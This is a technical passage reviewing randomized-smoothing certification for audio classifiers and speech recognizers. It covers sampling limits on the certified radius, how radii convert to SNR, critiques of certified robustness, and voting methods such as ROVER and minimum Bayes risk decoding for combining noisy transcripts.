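Certification is slow. With n = 100,000, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per photograph on one graphics card. They also describe a faster procedure for everyday use, which returns only the label. It classifies noisy copies of the input, tests whether the leading label is ahead of the next one by more than chance would explain, and abstains if it isn't. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per photograph and abstained on 12% of them. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

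An attacker can also exploit abstaining. A perturbation slightly shorter than R can't make another label win, but it can bring the leading label's probability down to just over one half. With a limited number of copies, the vote will then often be so close that the classifier abstains. A voice-controlled device would ignore the command or ask the speaker to repeat it, which may be all the attacker wanted.

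The same proof can guarantee that the leading label's probability stays above a level q higher than one half. Replacing the one half in step 5 with q gives a radius of σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For q = 60%, the radius is smaller by 0.25σ.

### Sampling limits the radius

In theory the radius has no upper limit, since Φ⁻¹(p) goes to infinity as p approaches 1. In practice the number of samples limits it. If all n copies get the same label, p could still be slightly below 1, and the lower bound is α^(1/n). The largest radius the algorithm can return is therefore

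R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

With n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, the bound on p is 0.9993 and the largest radius is 3.2σ. The limit rises very slowly with more samples:

| Noisy copies (n) | Highest possible bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Using a million copies instead of 10,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and increases the largest radius by 36%, which is less than 3 dB.

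Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which limited the radius to 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Their smoothed classifier was correct and certified at a radius of 1.5 on 29% of photographs, and at 2.0 on none. With louder noise, at σ = 1.0, it was certified at 2.0 on 19% of photographs, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 57% to 44%. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, certified a spoken-dialogue model against changes to its internal codes. They used 1,000 copies at σ = 0.25 and report a maximum radius of 0.616, or 2.46σ.

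### How quiet is a certified perturbation?

A radius in units of σ is hard to interpret as a sound level until it is converted to decibels. The conversion below combines the formula of Cohen and colleagues with the definition of SNR and is not a published result.

A recording has T samples, and noise with standard deviation σ in each of them has a total length very close to σ√T. The certified radius is at most 3.2σ with 10,000 noisy copies. The two SNRs are

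noise SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / (σ√T) )

certified SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / R )

Subtracting the first from the second removes both the loudness of the recording and σ:

certified SNR = noise SNR + 20 · log₁₀( √T / 3.2 )

At 16,000 samples a second, the last term is 32 dB for one second of audio and 42 dB for ten seconds. The table shows the loudest perturbation a certificate can cover when every noisy copy gets the same label.

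| Noise added by the defender | 1 second | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 52 dB | 59 dB | 62 dB | 67 dB |
| 10 dB | 42 dB | 49 dB | 52 dB | 57 dB |
| 0 dB (as loud as the speech) | 32 dB | 39 dB | 42 dB | 47 dB |

The gap exists because the proof uses only the component of the noise along δ, which has standard deviation σ however long the recording is. The rest of the noise contains nearly all the energy and makes the speech harder to recognize, but it doesn't increase the radius.

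*Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) describes the same mismatch for images. The noise has length σ√d, where d is the number of dimensions, but the certified radius is at most about 4σ. Changing the shape of the noise may not help much. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound for a broad class of symmetric noise distributions. The certified radius is always less than 5/√d times a radius that contains most of the noise. For Gaussian noise, this limit is about 5σ. The paper proposes smoothing in fewer dimensions as a remedy.

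Noise at 10 dB is realistic, since Olivier and Raj defended DeepSpeech2 with noise at roughly 7 to 14 dB. On a ten-second recording, smoothing with 10 dB noise can certify a label only against perturbations at 52 dB or quieter. Published attacks on undefended speech recognizers work at about 25 to 40 dB, so their perturbations have 4 to 22 times the largest amplitude the certificate covers. Those attacks targeted sentence recognizers, so this comparison of loudness doesn't predict that they would succeed against single-label classifiers.

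Solving the formula for the noise level shows how much noise is needed to cover a given attack. To certify a ten-second recording against a perturbation at 40 dB, the defender would need to add noise at −2 dB, slightly louder than the speech. At 27 dB, where the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on the undefended DeepSpeech2, the defender would need noise at −15 dB, more than five times the amplitude of the speech.

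Short commands are easier to protect. For a one-second clip, noise at 8 dB would be enough to cover a perturbation at 40 dB. A classifier that chooses among only a dozen words might still work in that much noise, especially if it was trained on noisy speech.

All these figures assume that every noisy copy gets the same label. When the copies disagree, the radius shrinks. If the bound on p is 0.9, the radius falls from 3.2σ to 1.28σ, and a perturbation has to be another 8 dB quieter to be covered. Louder noise raises σ but lowers p, so it doesn't always give a larger radius.

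### Can larger inputs tolerate louder noise?

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise, anticipating the objection that a fixed radius means less for larger inputs. They compare a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 × 56 and 224 × 224 pixels, both with noise at σ = 0.5. The bird is hard to make out in the small version but easy to see in the large one.

They also prove that larger images can have larger certified radii. Suppose a classifier works on small images with noise σ. A second classifier takes images with twice the width and height, averages each block of four pixels into one, and passes the result to the first classifier. Averaging four independent draws halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the second classifier can use noise of 2σ and get the same votes, which doubles its certified radius.

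The equivalent for sound is a higher sampling rate. A recognizer that works on 8,000 samples a second can instead take 16,000 and average each pair, which lets it use noise with √2 times the standard deviation. The radius grows by the same factor, but so does the norm of the recording, because it has twice as many samples. The certified SNR therefore stays the same.

A longer recording usually contains more words, but each word still takes up about as many samples, so the recognizer gets no extra detail about it. If a recognizer has to find a one-second command in a ten-second recording, the other nine seconds don't help it tolerate louder noise. The certified perturbation, however, has to be 10 dB quieter relative to the whole recording than it would be for one second of speech.

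The argument could hold for labels that depend on the whole recording, such as who is speaking or which machine is running. A longer recording gives the classifier more evidence for the same label, which may let it tolerate louder noise. Experiments would have to measure whether the tolerance grows fast enough to make up for the extra length.

### Certificates for spoken commands and environmental sounds

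Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) report certified results for single labels on real recordings in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*. They used Speech Commands, which has one-second clips of single words in 12 classes, with 5,074 test clips, and ESC-50, which has five-second environmental sounds, with 400 test clips in each of five folds. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already certified audio classifiers in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*. They combined smoothing with a generative model that removes noise, and reported certified accuracy on spoken commands more than 5% higher than their baselines.

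The classifier converts the waveform to a log-mel spectrogram, the logarithm of the energy in 64 mel bands, and passes it to a small convolutional network with four blocks. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues scaled every recording to the same root-mean-square (RMS) level before adding noise. They trained the classifier with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.005 and certified each clip using 10,000 noisy copies and a failure rate of 0.001.

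The table gives the share of clips that were both classified correctly and certified at a radius above zero. It also gives the certified SNR at the median radius. The noise SNRs are calculated from the paper's figures, which imply an RMS level of 1.

| σ | Noise SNR | Speech Commands: accuracy | Speech Commands: certified SNR | ESC-50: accuracy | ESC-50: certified SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 52.0 dB | 92.25% | 83.98 dB | 68.70% | 90.97 dB |
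| 0.005 | 46.0 dB | 92.55% | 77.96 dB | 68.53% | 84.95 dB |
| 0.01 | 40.0 dB | 92.65% | 71.94 dB | 68.17% | 78.93 dB |
| 0.02 | 34.0 dB | 92.10% | 65.92 dB | 65.53% | 72.91 dB |

All eight reported certified SNRs agree with the conversion formula. At σ = 0.02, for example, the noise is at 33.98 dB, and adding 31.94 dB for one second of audio gives the reported 65.92 dB.

They match because the median radius is always at the sampling limit. At σ = 0.0025 it is 0.007996, or 3.2σ, on both datasets. This means that in at least half of the clips behind that median, all 10,000 noisy copies got the same label. On Speech Commands, accuracy barely changed as the noise became eight times as strong, so louder noise would probably have certified larger perturbations. By the formula, noise at 10 dB could certify perturbations up to 42 dB on these clips, but the loudest noise tested was at 34 dB.

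The certified perturbations are very quiet. At 65.92 dB, the perturbation has about 1/2,000 of the amplitude of the speech. At 83.98 dB, it has about 1/16,000, which is less than the rounding error from saving the recording as a 16-bit file (around 81 dB for speech with an RMS level of a tenth of full scale).

In these experiments, the certified accuracy of 92% applies only to perturbations at least 26 dB quieter than those of an attack at 40 dB SNR, so the accuracy figures have to be read together with the SNR.

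### The same radius can describe different guarantees

Park, Chaudhari and colleagues argue mainly that a radius alone doesn't specify an audio certificate. Images have a standard numerical form, and researchers usually add noise directly to the pixel values. Audio passes through several stages, including resampling, volume adjustment and conversion to a spectrogram, and researchers can add noise at any of them.

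The recording's volume matters even when the noise goes into the waveform. Doubling the amplitude of a recording while keeping the same radius makes the certified perturbation 6 dB quieter relative to the speech. Duration matters too. The median radius of 0.007996 corresponds to 84 dB on Speech Commands and 91 dB on ESC-50, entirely because the ESC-50 clips are five times as long. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2025) plots radii between about 0.001 and 0.01 for speaker recognition, but they can't be compared with the radii above without knowing the length and volume of the recordings.

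Noise added to the log-mel spectrogram gives a certificate for changes to the spectrogram. This certificate can't be converted directly into a guarantee about sound, because computing the spectrogram discards information and takes a logarithm. A tiny change to the waveform can change the logarithm a lot where the recording is nearly silent, while a much bigger change may barely alter it where the recording is loud.

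On ESC-50 at σ = 0.02, smoothing the spectrogram gave a certified accuracy of 68.42%, compared with 65.53% for smoothing the waveform. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the same σ is a different amount of noise in each case, and only the waveform certificate limits what an attacker can do by adding sound. The difference is also about as large as the variation between runs, and on Speech Commands the order was reversed, with 91.59% for the spectrogram and 92.10% for the waveform.

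Many audio programs clip samples to the range from −1 to 1 or rescale the recording to a standard peak level. If a program does this after the noise is added, the theorem still holds for perturbations of the waveform within R, but the certificate applies to the processing step and the classifier together, not to the classifier alone.

At σ = 0.0025, clipping reduced the certified accuracy on Speech Commands by about 12 points, to 80.05%, and on ESC-50 by 15 points, to 53.70%. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues also measured the total change between the original recording and what the classifier received. With clipping, that change was 272 times as large as the noise on Speech Commands and 231 times as large on ESC-50. With peak rescaling, it was about 351 times as large on both.

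These ratios probably reflect the volume setting more than the effect of clipping in general. At an RMS level of 1, much of the waveform lies outside the range from −1 to 1, so clipping cuts off a large part of the sound. The ratio of 272 means the change had about 68% of the amplitude of the original recording. At a normal volume, few samples would reach the limit and clipping would have little effect.

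The result for peak rescaling is harder to explain. The paper's formula restores the noisy recording to the original's peak level, and noise this quiet hardly changes the peak, so the ratio should be close to 1. A ratio of 351 would make sense if the program had instead scaled the peak to 1, which would make the whole recording much quieter. Either way, the experiment supports the recommendation by Park, Chaudhari and colleagues that every certificate state where the noise was added, how the volume was set, the radius, its SNR equivalent, and any processing after the noise.

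### Changes that the radius doesn't cover

The certificate covers only perturbations below a certain L2 norm. Attackers often work under other limits, and some harmless changes to a recording have a large L2 norm.

An L-infinity limit of ε on every sample allows an L2 norm of up to ε√T, so the certificate covers all such perturbations only if ε is less than R/√T. With σ = 0.02 and a ten-second recording, this bound is 0.00016, or about 5 steps on the 16-bit scale. The L-infinity attacks that Mehlman and colleagues tested had limits of 0.005 and 0.01, roughly 30 and 60 times as large.

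Other noise distributions can't do much better here. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a large class of them, the largest certifiable L-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as it does with Gaussian noise. Smoothing may still stop L-infinity attacks in practice. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) found that it worked well on speaker recognition in experiments with particular L-infinity attacks.

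Attacks based on frequency masking hide a perturbation under louder speech. The L2 norm counts energy equally at every frequency and moment, so a perturbation can be inaudible and still be far outside the certified radius. In Shamsaie and Modarressi's experiments, the certificate covered only perturbations about 26 dB below the masking threshold, while the attacks they studied ranged from 20 dB below the threshold up to the threshold itself.

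The certificate also excludes changes that no listener would notice and that probably wouldn't affect the recognizer. Turning up the volume by 1% adds a copy of the recording at a hundredth of its amplitude. That is a perturbation at 40 dB, so a certificate at 52 dB doesn't cover it.

Small shifts in time are even further outside the certificate's range. Delaying a 500 Hz tone by one sample, or 1/16,000 of a second, changes it by about 20% of its amplitude, which is only 14 dB below the tone itself. The change is larger for higher tones. The certificate therefore doesn't limit an attacker who can slightly shift or stretch the audio instead of adding sound to it.

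### Does certification make a system secure?

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often overstate the protection that certificates give. The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label, but papers commonly present it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The recording being certified may also already be an attack.

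The difference matters because a deployed system never has the original recording to compare with. Suppose a speaker says "no" and an attacker's perturbation makes the smoothed classifier output "yes". If enough noisy copies of the attacked recording also produce "yes", the algorithm will certify that answer. The certificate is correct, since no small change to the attacked recording will change the output, but the certified answer is the one the attacker caused.

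A certificate can rule this out only with an assumption about the attacker. If the perturbation is known to be smaller than the radius certified for the received recording, the original recording must have the same label. At a certified SNR of 52 dB, the operator would have to assume that any perturbation was at least 52 dB quieter than the recording, but published attacks are louder, at 25 to 40 dB. Even if the assumption holds, the shared label could be wrong, because the classifier may have misclassified the original. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a useless classifier that gives the same label to every input with probability 0.75 and therefore certifies every input.

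Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie close to a boundary, but the theory doesn't guarantee this. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only information an operator can rely on is the absence of a certificate. They also warn that publishing the radius helps attackers by revealing which perturbations are too small to be worth trying, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

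Cullen and colleagues accept that some protection is better than none, but they expect operators who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other defenses, and they call the likely outcome security theater. They also reject the argument that certificates are still meant only for specialists, since managers and customers will eventually see the claims without their conditions.

Their criticism is mainly about how people present and use certificates, and it doesn't dispute the theorem. For audio, reporting the certified SNR beside the SNR of known attacks is a simple way to address some of it. "Certified accuracy 92%" is easy to misunderstand. If operators instead read "No added sound quieter than 66 dB below the speech can change the label of a typical clip", they can see that an attack 40 dB below the speech is not covered.

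## How can many noisy transcripts be combined into one?

A smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes, and its guarantee requires that label to get more than half of them. This works poorly for sentences, because a recognizer rarely produces the same sentence twice from noisy audio. If it gets each word right with probability 0.9, independently of the other words, it gets a whole 20-word sentence right with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. For the correct sentence to win more than half the votes, each word would have to be right at least 96.6% of the time.

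Real transcripts vary even more. With noise 15 dB below the speech, Olivier and Raj typically got 100 different transcripts from 100 passes, even with their most stable models. A transcript with a 2% chance of appearing on each pass would appear at least twice in about 60% of such experiments, so even the likeliest transcript probably had less than a 2% chance. They estimate that it would take thousands of passes to find the likeliest transcript, or even one likelier than average.

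When no transcript repeats, a vote over whole sentences is a tie, and the winner is as arbitrary as the result of a single pass. Żelasko and colleagues ran the recognizer once instead of voting. This takes little compute, but it limits the noise to a level that the recognizer can handle in one attempt.

### Averaging the scores before decoding

The defender can also combine the passes before they become text. In a CTC model such as DeepSpeech2, the number of time steps depends only on the length of the recording, so the character scores from all the noisy copies line up. The defender can average these scores and decode the result once. This is harder with encoder-decoder models, because each score depends on the words the decoder has already output, which differ between passes.

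Olivier and Raj point out that averaging scores may be a weakness because attacks can produce very large scores, and one of these can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose that at one time step, nine of ten noisy copies score "o" higher than "i" by 2, and the tenth scores "i" higher by 30. The average favors "i" by 1.2, although "o" would win a vote by nine to one. The guarantee for smoothed classifiers also depends on counting every pass equally, regardless of the model's confidence.

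Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores reduces this problem because no probability can exceed 1. If "o" and "i" are the only candidates in the example, "o" is chosen, with an average probability of 0.79. Mehlman and colleagues averaged probabilities in their smoothing baseline.

### Voting word by word

Olivier and Raj got their best results by voting on words instead of sentences. They used Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction (ROVER), which Fiscus, in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, introduced in 1997 at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ROVER combines transcripts as follows:

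1. Turn the first transcript into a chain of slots with one word in each.
2. Align the second transcript with the chain by dynamic programming. This is the calculation behind the word error rate.
3. Add the words of the second transcript to the chain. A word that matches or replaces an earlier word goes into the same slot. If the second transcript has no word for a slot, that slot gets a silent entry. If it has an extra word, the word gets a new slot, with a silent entry for each earlier transcript.
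4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every remaining transcript.
5. In each slot, choose the entry with the most votes. If silence wins, output nothing for that slot.

Aligning all the transcripts at once would be more accurate, but the search would need one dimension per transcript. Fiscus therefore merged them one at a time, so the result can depend on their order.

The table shows an invented example, in which the speaker says "lock the back door at ten" and the recognizer transcribes five noisy copies. A dash stands for silence.

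| Pass | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 | Slot 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lock | – | the | back | door | at | then |
| 2 | lock | up | the | back | door | at | ten |
| 3 | lock | – | the | bag | door | – | ten |
| 4 | lock | – | the | back | door | at | ten |
| 5 | look | – | the | back | door | at | ten |
| Vote | lock | – | the | back | door | at | ten |

All five sentences are different, so a vote over whole sentences would tie and have a one in five chance of returning the right command. Voting word by word recovers the command because no mistake occurs in more than one pass. In slot 2, four of the five votes are for silence, which removes the extra "up". In slot 6, four votes are for "at" and one is for silence, so the missing "at" is restored.

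With few transcripts, ties are common. When Fiscus combined three recognizers, ties occurred in 5,320 of about 30,000 words, and the program broke them arbitrarily. One remedy is to add the recognizer's confidence to the score of each candidate word w:

score(w) = α · (share of votes for w) + (1 − α) · (confidence in w)

The constant α sets the relative weight of votes and confidence. In Fiscus's main test, with five recognizers, adding confidence lowered the WER only from 39.7% to 39.4%. Olivier and Raj also tried confidence scores, taken from DeepSpeech2's output probabilities, and saw no improvement.

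Olivier and Raj also give ROVER the time of each word, which helps it align the transcripts. DeepSpeech2 provides these times directly because it labels every time step. For a Transformer recognizer, they estimate each word's time less precisely, from the part of the audio the model weighted most when producing that word.

### A sentence that no pass produced

ROVER votes on each slot separately, without checking whether the winning words belong together. The result can be a sentence that appears in none of the transcripts. In a second invented example, the speaker says "repeat the last message" and the five transcripts are:

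- delete the lost message
- delete the past message
- delete the list message
- repeat the last message
- repeat the last message

"Delete" wins the first slot by three votes to two. "Last" wins the third slot with two votes, because the other three passes each have a different word there. ROVER therefore outputs "delete the last message". No pass produced that sentence, and it reverses the speaker's intention. A vote over whole sentences would have returned the correct command.

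The new sentence is still a reasonable choice if the goal is to minimize word errors. It differs from each of the five transcripts by one word, for a total of 5, while the correct command differs from three of them by two words each, for a total of 6. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding and System Combination*, Xu, Povey and colleagues (2010) give an example with the same structure, in which the sentence with the fewest expected word errors is one to which the model gives zero probability. They warn that minimizing word errors generally increases the share of sentences that contain an error. That may be acceptable for captions, but it can be a problem for a device that carries out commands.

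### How much voting helps

Olivier and Raj compared the voting methods on ordinary speech from LibriSpeech, using a DeepSpeech2 model that they had not trained on noise. Without added noise, its WER was 9.7%. The two noise levels in the table correspond to SNRs of about 10 to 14 dB and 7 to 11 dB for most recordings.

| Method | Passes | WER at σ = 0.01 | WER at σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 1 | 27% | 63% |
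| Majority over sentences | 100 | 27% | 69% |
| Averaged scores | 100 | 25% | 62% |
| ROVER | 8 | 21% | 52% |
| ROVER | 16 | 20% | 50% |
| ROVER | 32 | 20% | 50% |

ROVER with 8 passes did better than either of the other methods with 100 passes. The majority vote gave no improvement at the lower noise level and was 6 points worse than a single pass at the higher one. This may be because the few transcripts that repeat in heavy noise are very short or empty, since these have fewer ways to vary. Even with ROVER, the WER at σ = 0.01 was twice that of the unprotected model. The table doesn't show whether voting helps when the recording contains an attack.

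ROVER reduces errors much less than it would if the errors in different passes were independent. A WER of 27% means roughly that each word has a 27% chance of being wrong in each pass, if we ignore insertions. If those errors were independent, the correct word would get half of 16 votes or fewer only 4% of the time. The measured WER after voting was 20%.

The errors are correlated because every pass uses the same model on the same speech. With a WER of 27%, a vote would correct nearly all the errors if each word failed in 27% of the passes, but none if the same 27% of the words failed in every pass. DeepSpeech2 seems closer to the second case. It probably repeats most of its ordinary mistakes in every noisy copy, and the noise is likely to mask quiet sounds each time. The results for 16 and 32 passes support this explanation, because more votes would keep lowering the WER if the remaining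 errors were random.

Audhkhasi, Zavou and colleagues (2014), in *Theoretical analysis of diversity in an ensemble of automatic speech recognition systems*, proved an approximate formula for this effect:

WER after voting ≈ average WER of the transcripts − average WER of the transcripts measured against the voted one

The last term measures how much the transcripts differ from the result of the vote. If the transcripts are identical, the term is zero and voting doesn't help. But the term also increases when the passes put different wrong words in the same slot, and then the vote still can't find the right word. This may be why 100 different transcripts contain less useful information than their number suggests.

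Variety is easier to get from different recognizers than from a single one. Audhkhasi, Zavou and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical link between hypothesis diversity and fusion performance*, combined transcripts of a US presidential debate and found that systems trained on different data had the most varied outputs and gave the lowest WER after voting. More recently, *Sommelier* (2026) used ROVER to combine the outputs of Whisper Large v3, Canary and Parakeet, and reports a WER of 3.92%, compared with 6.26% for Whisper alone. Whisper sometimes repeated "Yeah" several times where Canary had transcribed a full sentence, and the combination corrected such errors. Voting among Whisper's own outputs couldn't correct a mistake that Whisper made on every noisy copy.

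These improvements are hard to compare because the recordings and baselines differ. Combining three recognizers in *Sommelier* reduced the WER by 37%, while combining Fiscus's five reduced it by 12% relative to the best of them. Combining 16 noisy passes of DeepSpeech2 reduced it by 26% at the lower noise level and 21% at the higher one. Some of *Sommelier*'s gain may also come from Canary or Parakeet being more accurate than Whisper.

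### What voting costs

Most of the computation comes from running the recognizer many times. Olivier and Raj chose 16 passes partly because a graphics card can usually process 16 copies of a recording as a single batch, which keeps the delay short. NVIDIA's CTC model is 19 times as fast as Whisper Large v3, so it could transcribe 16 copies in less time than Whisper takes to transcribe one.

Voting also takes time. Olivier and Raj found that ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts, probably because it has to align each new transcript with a chain that already contains more slots and candidate words. They consider more than 50 transcripts impractical, and the public version of the program doesn't allow more than that by default. With 16 transcripts, the voting time is negligible and the WER is already as low as with 32. *LV-ROVER* (2017) also describes ROVER as computationally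 intensive, even with its approximate alignment, and proposes a variant that can combine hundreds of systems.

Despite these limits, the original method remains popular for combining recognizers. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews two competitions in transcribing conversations recorded by distant microphones. Almost all the entries combined several recognizers, most often with ROVER. According to the review, ROVER is still competitive with more complicated methods.

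### Choosing the most central transcript

Instead of assembling a new sentence, the defender can choose the transcript that is closest to all the others. If the transcripts are t₁ to tₙ, the method returns the tᵢ with the smallest total

D(tᵢ) = d(tᵢ, t₁) + d(tᵢ, t₂) + … + d(tᵢ, tₙ)

where d is the edit distance, or the number of word errors that separate two transcripts. This choice is known as the set median. It is a simple form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the sentence with the lowest expected error, given the probability of each possible transcript. Center smoothing uses a related idea to obtain a guarantee.

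In the "lock the back door" example, the correct transcript has a total distance of 5 and the others have totals of 8 to 11, so this method also recovers the command. In the "repeat the last message" example, all five transcripts tie at 6. The method may therefore return a wrong transcript, but it can't return "delete the last message", because that sentence isn't one of the five.

The calculation takes little compute for short lists. Sixteen transcripts form 120 pairs, and 100 transcripts form 4,950. Comparing two 20-word sentences takes about 400 steps, so the longer list needs about 2 million steps. Olivier and Raj didn't test this method, so we don't know how it would compare with ROVER on their noisy transcripts.

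The idea dates from the same time as ROVER. *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring* (Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub, 1997) showed that the most probable sentence is not always the one with the fewest expected word errors, and that the difference matters most when error rates are high. *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors* (Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney, 2010) explains that the difference doesn't matter when one sentence has a probability of at least one half, because the sentence vote, the word vote and minimum Bayes risk decoding can then all return that sentence.

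For minimum Bayes risk decoding, the reason is short. Let s be a sentence with probability p, and let w be any other sentence at distance d(s, w) from it. Choosing w instead of s adds d(s, w) errors whenever s is correct. When some other sentence is correct, choosing w can save at most d(s, w) errors, by the triangle inequality. The expected number of errors therefore rises by at least

p · d(s, w) − (1 − p) · d(s, w) = (2p − 1) · d(s, w)

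which is never negative when p is at least one half.

Schlüter and colleagues use this condition to estimate that the choice of method begins to matter above a WER of 1 − (1/2)^(1/M) for sentences of M words, or 3.4% for 20 words. On read newspaper text, the methods disagreed on only 4.2% of the sentences, and minimum Bayes risk decoding lowered the WER from 3.95% to 3.78%. DeepSpeech2's WER of 27% in noise is far above the threshold, which fits the large differences between voting methods in Olivier and Raj's results.

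Schlüter and colleagues also relate the word vote to minimum Bayes risk decoding. If every transcript is aligned with the same starting sentence, the word vote minimizes an upper bound on the expected edit distance. The result can serve as the starting sentence for another round, and the expected distance never increases between rounds. Unlike the set median, this procedure can find a better sentence than any on the list.

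### Recent results for speech recognition

In *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, Jinnai (2025) tested minimum Bayes risk decoding on Whisper. The decoder produced each set of transcripts from a single recording by choosing each token at random according to its probability. Jinnai measured closeness between transcripts with BLEU, a machine translation score that counts shared sequences of words, and compared the results with those of beam search, which looks for the most probable transcript.

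On clean LibriSpeech recordings, four samples lowered the WER of Whisper Large v3 from 3.6% to 3.1%, and 64 samples lowered it to 2.9%. The method also helped when Jinnai mixed background noise into the speech:

| Background noise (SNR) | Beam search, WER | Minimum Bayes risk with 64 samples, WER |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 10 dB | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| 0 dB | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| −10 dB | 29.0% | 23.5% |

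To save computation, Jinnai suggests starting with a few samples and doubling the number until the method chooses the same transcript twice in a row.

Short utterances were an exception. On recordings of meetings, which contain many one-word replies, the WER rose from 38.0% to 56.8%. Jinnai traced the problem to utterances of fewer than six words, where BLEU often detects no overlap and so can't distinguish the candidates. Voice commands are often this short. Edit distance wouldn't have quite the same problem, because any two different one-word transcripts are at distance 1, so the method becomes a majority vote.

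Jinnai also tried a CTC model, but its probabilities were so concentrated that random sampling produced the same transcript every time unless the sampling was random enough to ruin the output. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because each pass receives different audio.

*The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (Novosad, 2026) found less benefit. It tested eleven ways to choose among 16 candidate transcripts from a CTC model, using only the model's own scores and internal features. None of them, including minimum Bayes risk decoding, was significantly better than the model's ordinary output, although always picking the best candidate would have lowered the WER from 6.02% to 4.44%. Weighting 128 candidates with RoBERTa, a separate language model, lowered the WER on another test set from 5.96% to 5.42%, but the improvement was no longer significant when the background noise was as loud as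 the speech.

*Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) likewise reports that minimum Bayes risk selection among 17 candidates did not improve speech recognition. Choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability lowered the WER by 24.9 points.

These mixed results are consistent with a limitation that Jinnai describes. The method chooses the most central transcript from the model's own outputs, so if most of them contain the same mistake, the chosen transcript will probably contain it too.

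## What can be guaranteed when the output is a sentence?

Adding different noise to the same recording usually produces a different transcript each time, so no exact transcript comes near the probability of one half that the theorem for labels requires. Olivier and Raj therefore proposed a weaker guarantee, that most of these transcripts stay close to one particular sentence.

### Turning a transcript into a yes-or-no question

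Choose a reference sentence s and a tolerance k. For each noisy copy of the recording, ask whether the transcript has a WER below k when measured against s. The answer is yes or no, so the recognizer and the question together form a classifier with two labels, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to it directly. This gives Olivier and Raj's Proposition 1:

If P( WER(f(x + ε), s) < k ) ≥ p > 1/2, then P( WER(f(x + δ + ε), s) < k ) > 1/2 for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

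Here f is the recognizer, x the recording, ε the defender's noise and δ the attacker's perturbation. Proposition 2 states the same result for the two-label classifier, and Proposition 3 turns it into an algorithm:

1. Transcribe a first batch of noisy copies and combine the transcripts with ROVER. The result is the reference sentence s.
2. Transcribe n new noisy copies and count how many of the transcripts are within the tolerance of s.
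3. From this count, compute the radius or abstain, exactly as for a single label.

Olivier and Raj don't say how to choose k, except that it could be any value that suits the application. The defender has to choose this tolerance before counting in step 2, because picking the one that gives the best result afterward would invalidate the bound.

### How many errors to allow

A low tolerance makes the guarantee more useful, but it also lowers p and so shrinks the radius. Suppose each word in a 20-word sentence has a 0.1 probability of being wrong in each noisy pass, independently of the others. That error rate is close to the 11% WER that Olivier and Raj measured for single passes of DeepSpeech2 at σ = 0.01, after fine-tuning the model on noisy speech.

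The table shows the calculated, not measured, result for each tolerance. The calculations ignore inserted words, and the last column assumes a ten-second recording and noise at 10 dB.

| Errors allowed | WER | Noisy passes within tolerance | Radius | Certified SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 39% | none | none |
| 2 | 10% | 68% | 0.46σ | 69 dB |
| 3 | 15% | 87% | 1.11σ | 61 dB |
| 4 | 20% | 96% | 1.72σ | 57 dB |
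| 5 | 25% | 98.9% | 2.28σ | 55 dB |
| 6 | 30% | 99.8% | 2.82σ | 53 dB |

With one error allowed, there is no certificate, because fewer than half of the passes stay within that limit. Allowing four errors gives a radius of 1.72σ, but one word in five may be wrong. Even with six errors allowed, the certificate covers only perturbations at 53 dB or quieter, while published attacks on undefended recognizers succeed with louder perturbations, at about 25 to 40 dB.

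Real errors are not independent, which can make certification easier or harder. DeepSpeech2 seems to repeat many of its mistakes in every pass. Those mistakes also appear in the reference sentence, so they don't count against the tolerance, and the transcripts may be more stable than the WER suggests. But errors also cluster in difficult recordings, where a strict tolerance may give no certificate.

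The bound behind Proposition 1 holds for every tolerance, so it also limits the average number of errors. If a share F of the noisy transcripts are within j errors of s, then after a perturbation δ the share is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(F) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

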